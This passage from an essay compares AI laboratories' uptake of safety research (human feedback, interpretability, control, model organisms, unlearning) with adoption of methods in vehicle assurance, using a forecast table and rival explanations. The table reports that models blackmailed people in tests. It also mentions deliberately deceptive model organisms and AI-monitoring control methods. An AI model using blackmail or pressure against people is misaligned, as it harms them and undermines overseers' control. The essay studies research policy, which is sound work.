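| Better human feedback | 39% | Continued work, mainly on methods close to use | RLHF's successors spread; debate did not |
| Interpretability | 24% | No sharp decline | Work continued, but two leading teams turned to practical uses |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | No sharp decline | Laboratories used them to apply capability thresholds |
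| Honest AI | 4% | Some growth | Laboratories monitor models' written reasoning |
| Power-seeking | 4% | Growth if models begin to show it | Anthropic changed its training after models blackmailed people in tests |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) | 3% | Some growth | Developers filtered training data instead |
| Safety by design, such as AI with proofs of safety | 3% | Continued neglect | No leading laboratory is known to have released such a system |
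| Model organisms (models with deliberate flaws, for study) | 1% | Continued neglect, except perhaps at Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI both trained such models |
| Control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) | 0% | Some growth if outsiders showed promise | Using one AI agent to review another became common |

Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to neglect risks from AI systems interacting with each other, but the nine cases don't test that prediction. They correctly expected more use of AI in safety research.

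This is a respectable record but a weak test. The forecasts were about how much research companies would do, not whether they would use the results. Most were also vague enough to be hard to get wrong, and the paper counts behind the forecasts were rough. In the comments on *IAPS*, a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's work in his field. Delaney replied that neither of the study's two searches had found those papers, and accepted this as a limitation.

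The successes don't all support the theory about incentives. The optimistic forecast for control came true, but incentives explain little of that success. Another commenter had asked why the forecast was optimistic when companies had published nothing on control and seemed to have little reason to. Delaney and colleagues had found nothing that would stop companies from working on it, but no strong incentive to do so either.

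The wrong predictions are more informative. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would avoid model organisms because deliberately building a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. They left the values of companies' staff out of the analysis, which was reasonable because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of research. But the interests of the companies' researchers may have mattered more than the risk of alarm or regulation, at least at Anthropic, which also wrote most of the interpretability papers.

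They also wrote in a footnote that leaving dangerous material out of the training data would probably work less well than unlearning, because a model might infer what was missing or lose too much general ability. *Deep Ignorance* later reported much more encouraging results for filtering. Incentives can help predict what companies will want, but not which method will work.

### Rival explanations

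Some methods may have low uptake simply because they aren't good enough yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems on which experts lack a scientific or technical consensus from those where they agree but companies have failed to act. The seven predictors are most useful for explaining the failures to act. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simpler tool in a fair test, so incentives and training aren't needed to explain why Google DeepMind decided not to build its safeguards on them.

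Hindsight is harder to rule out. The predictors look clearer now partly because we know which facts turned out to matter. In early 2019, RSS had a free software library, authors at a major supplier, a planned Chinese standard and support from Baidu, and Intel would soon lead an IEEE standards group. Anyone who scored it on the seven predictors would probably have expected wide use. In 2017, researchers had used RLHF to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, but there was no product for it to improve. Its authors worked at AI laboratories, but it would have scored badly on most of the other predictors.

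The sample is also very small, with only nine methods, five of them adopted. A predictor present in exactly five of the nine cases would match the adopted five by chance one time in 126. With seven such predictors, the chance that at least one would match is about one in 18. None of the seven actually matches the adopted five exactly. All nine methods are famous, so the comparison leaves out obscure research.

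Companies might also have found some of the ideas without the research. OpenAI filtered its training data before *Deep Ignorance*, and Moonshot seems to have reached its own version by looking at its test results. Two groups came up with inoculation prompting independently. For methods like these, a good fit with existing pipelines may just mean the idea is obvious to anyone who works on them. The research could still improve the method or show where it fails, but it would not be the reason companies started using it.

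This explanation is much less convincing for STPA, because the SAE standard takes the method's terms and steps directly from Leveson's work. It also doesn't easily explain direct preference optimisation (DPO). Companies adopted DPO's mathematical shortcut within months of outside researchers publishing it. They might have found the shortcut eventually, but the paper almost certainly led them to use it sooner.

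### Differences between alignment and vehicle assurance

The best predictors of whether a laboratory adopts an alignment technique seem to be whether it fits the training pipeline and whether its authors work there. A laboratory can try a new training method on its own model, measure the result within weeks and use the method in the next release. Evidence at production scale is therefore relatively easy to get, though mostly for the laboratory itself. DPO shows that methods from outsiders can also be adopted when they are simple enough to try in this way. Regulators seem to have had almost no influence on which training methods laboratories chose.

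Adoption in vehicle and aircraft assurance depends much more on regulators, accidents and standards committees than it does in AI laboratories. A carmaker needs its suppliers to cooperate and, in many countries, an authority to approve the result. It can't easily measure how many deaths a safety case prevents by trying it on a few hundred vehicles. Training staff matters more too, because people have to carry out a hazard analysis or write a safety case each time, whereas a laboratory can build a method for training models into its software once and reuse it for the next model.

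Capability thresholds and safety cases for frontier models are closer to vehicle assurance than to RLHF, because they are written arguments and commitments that can delay a product and that customers don't notice. Laboratories adopted thresholds before any law required them, but California and the EU have since given companies legal reasons to keep their frameworks. Demand from regulators may therefore become as important for these methods as it is for vehicles, even if laboratories keep choosing their own training methods.
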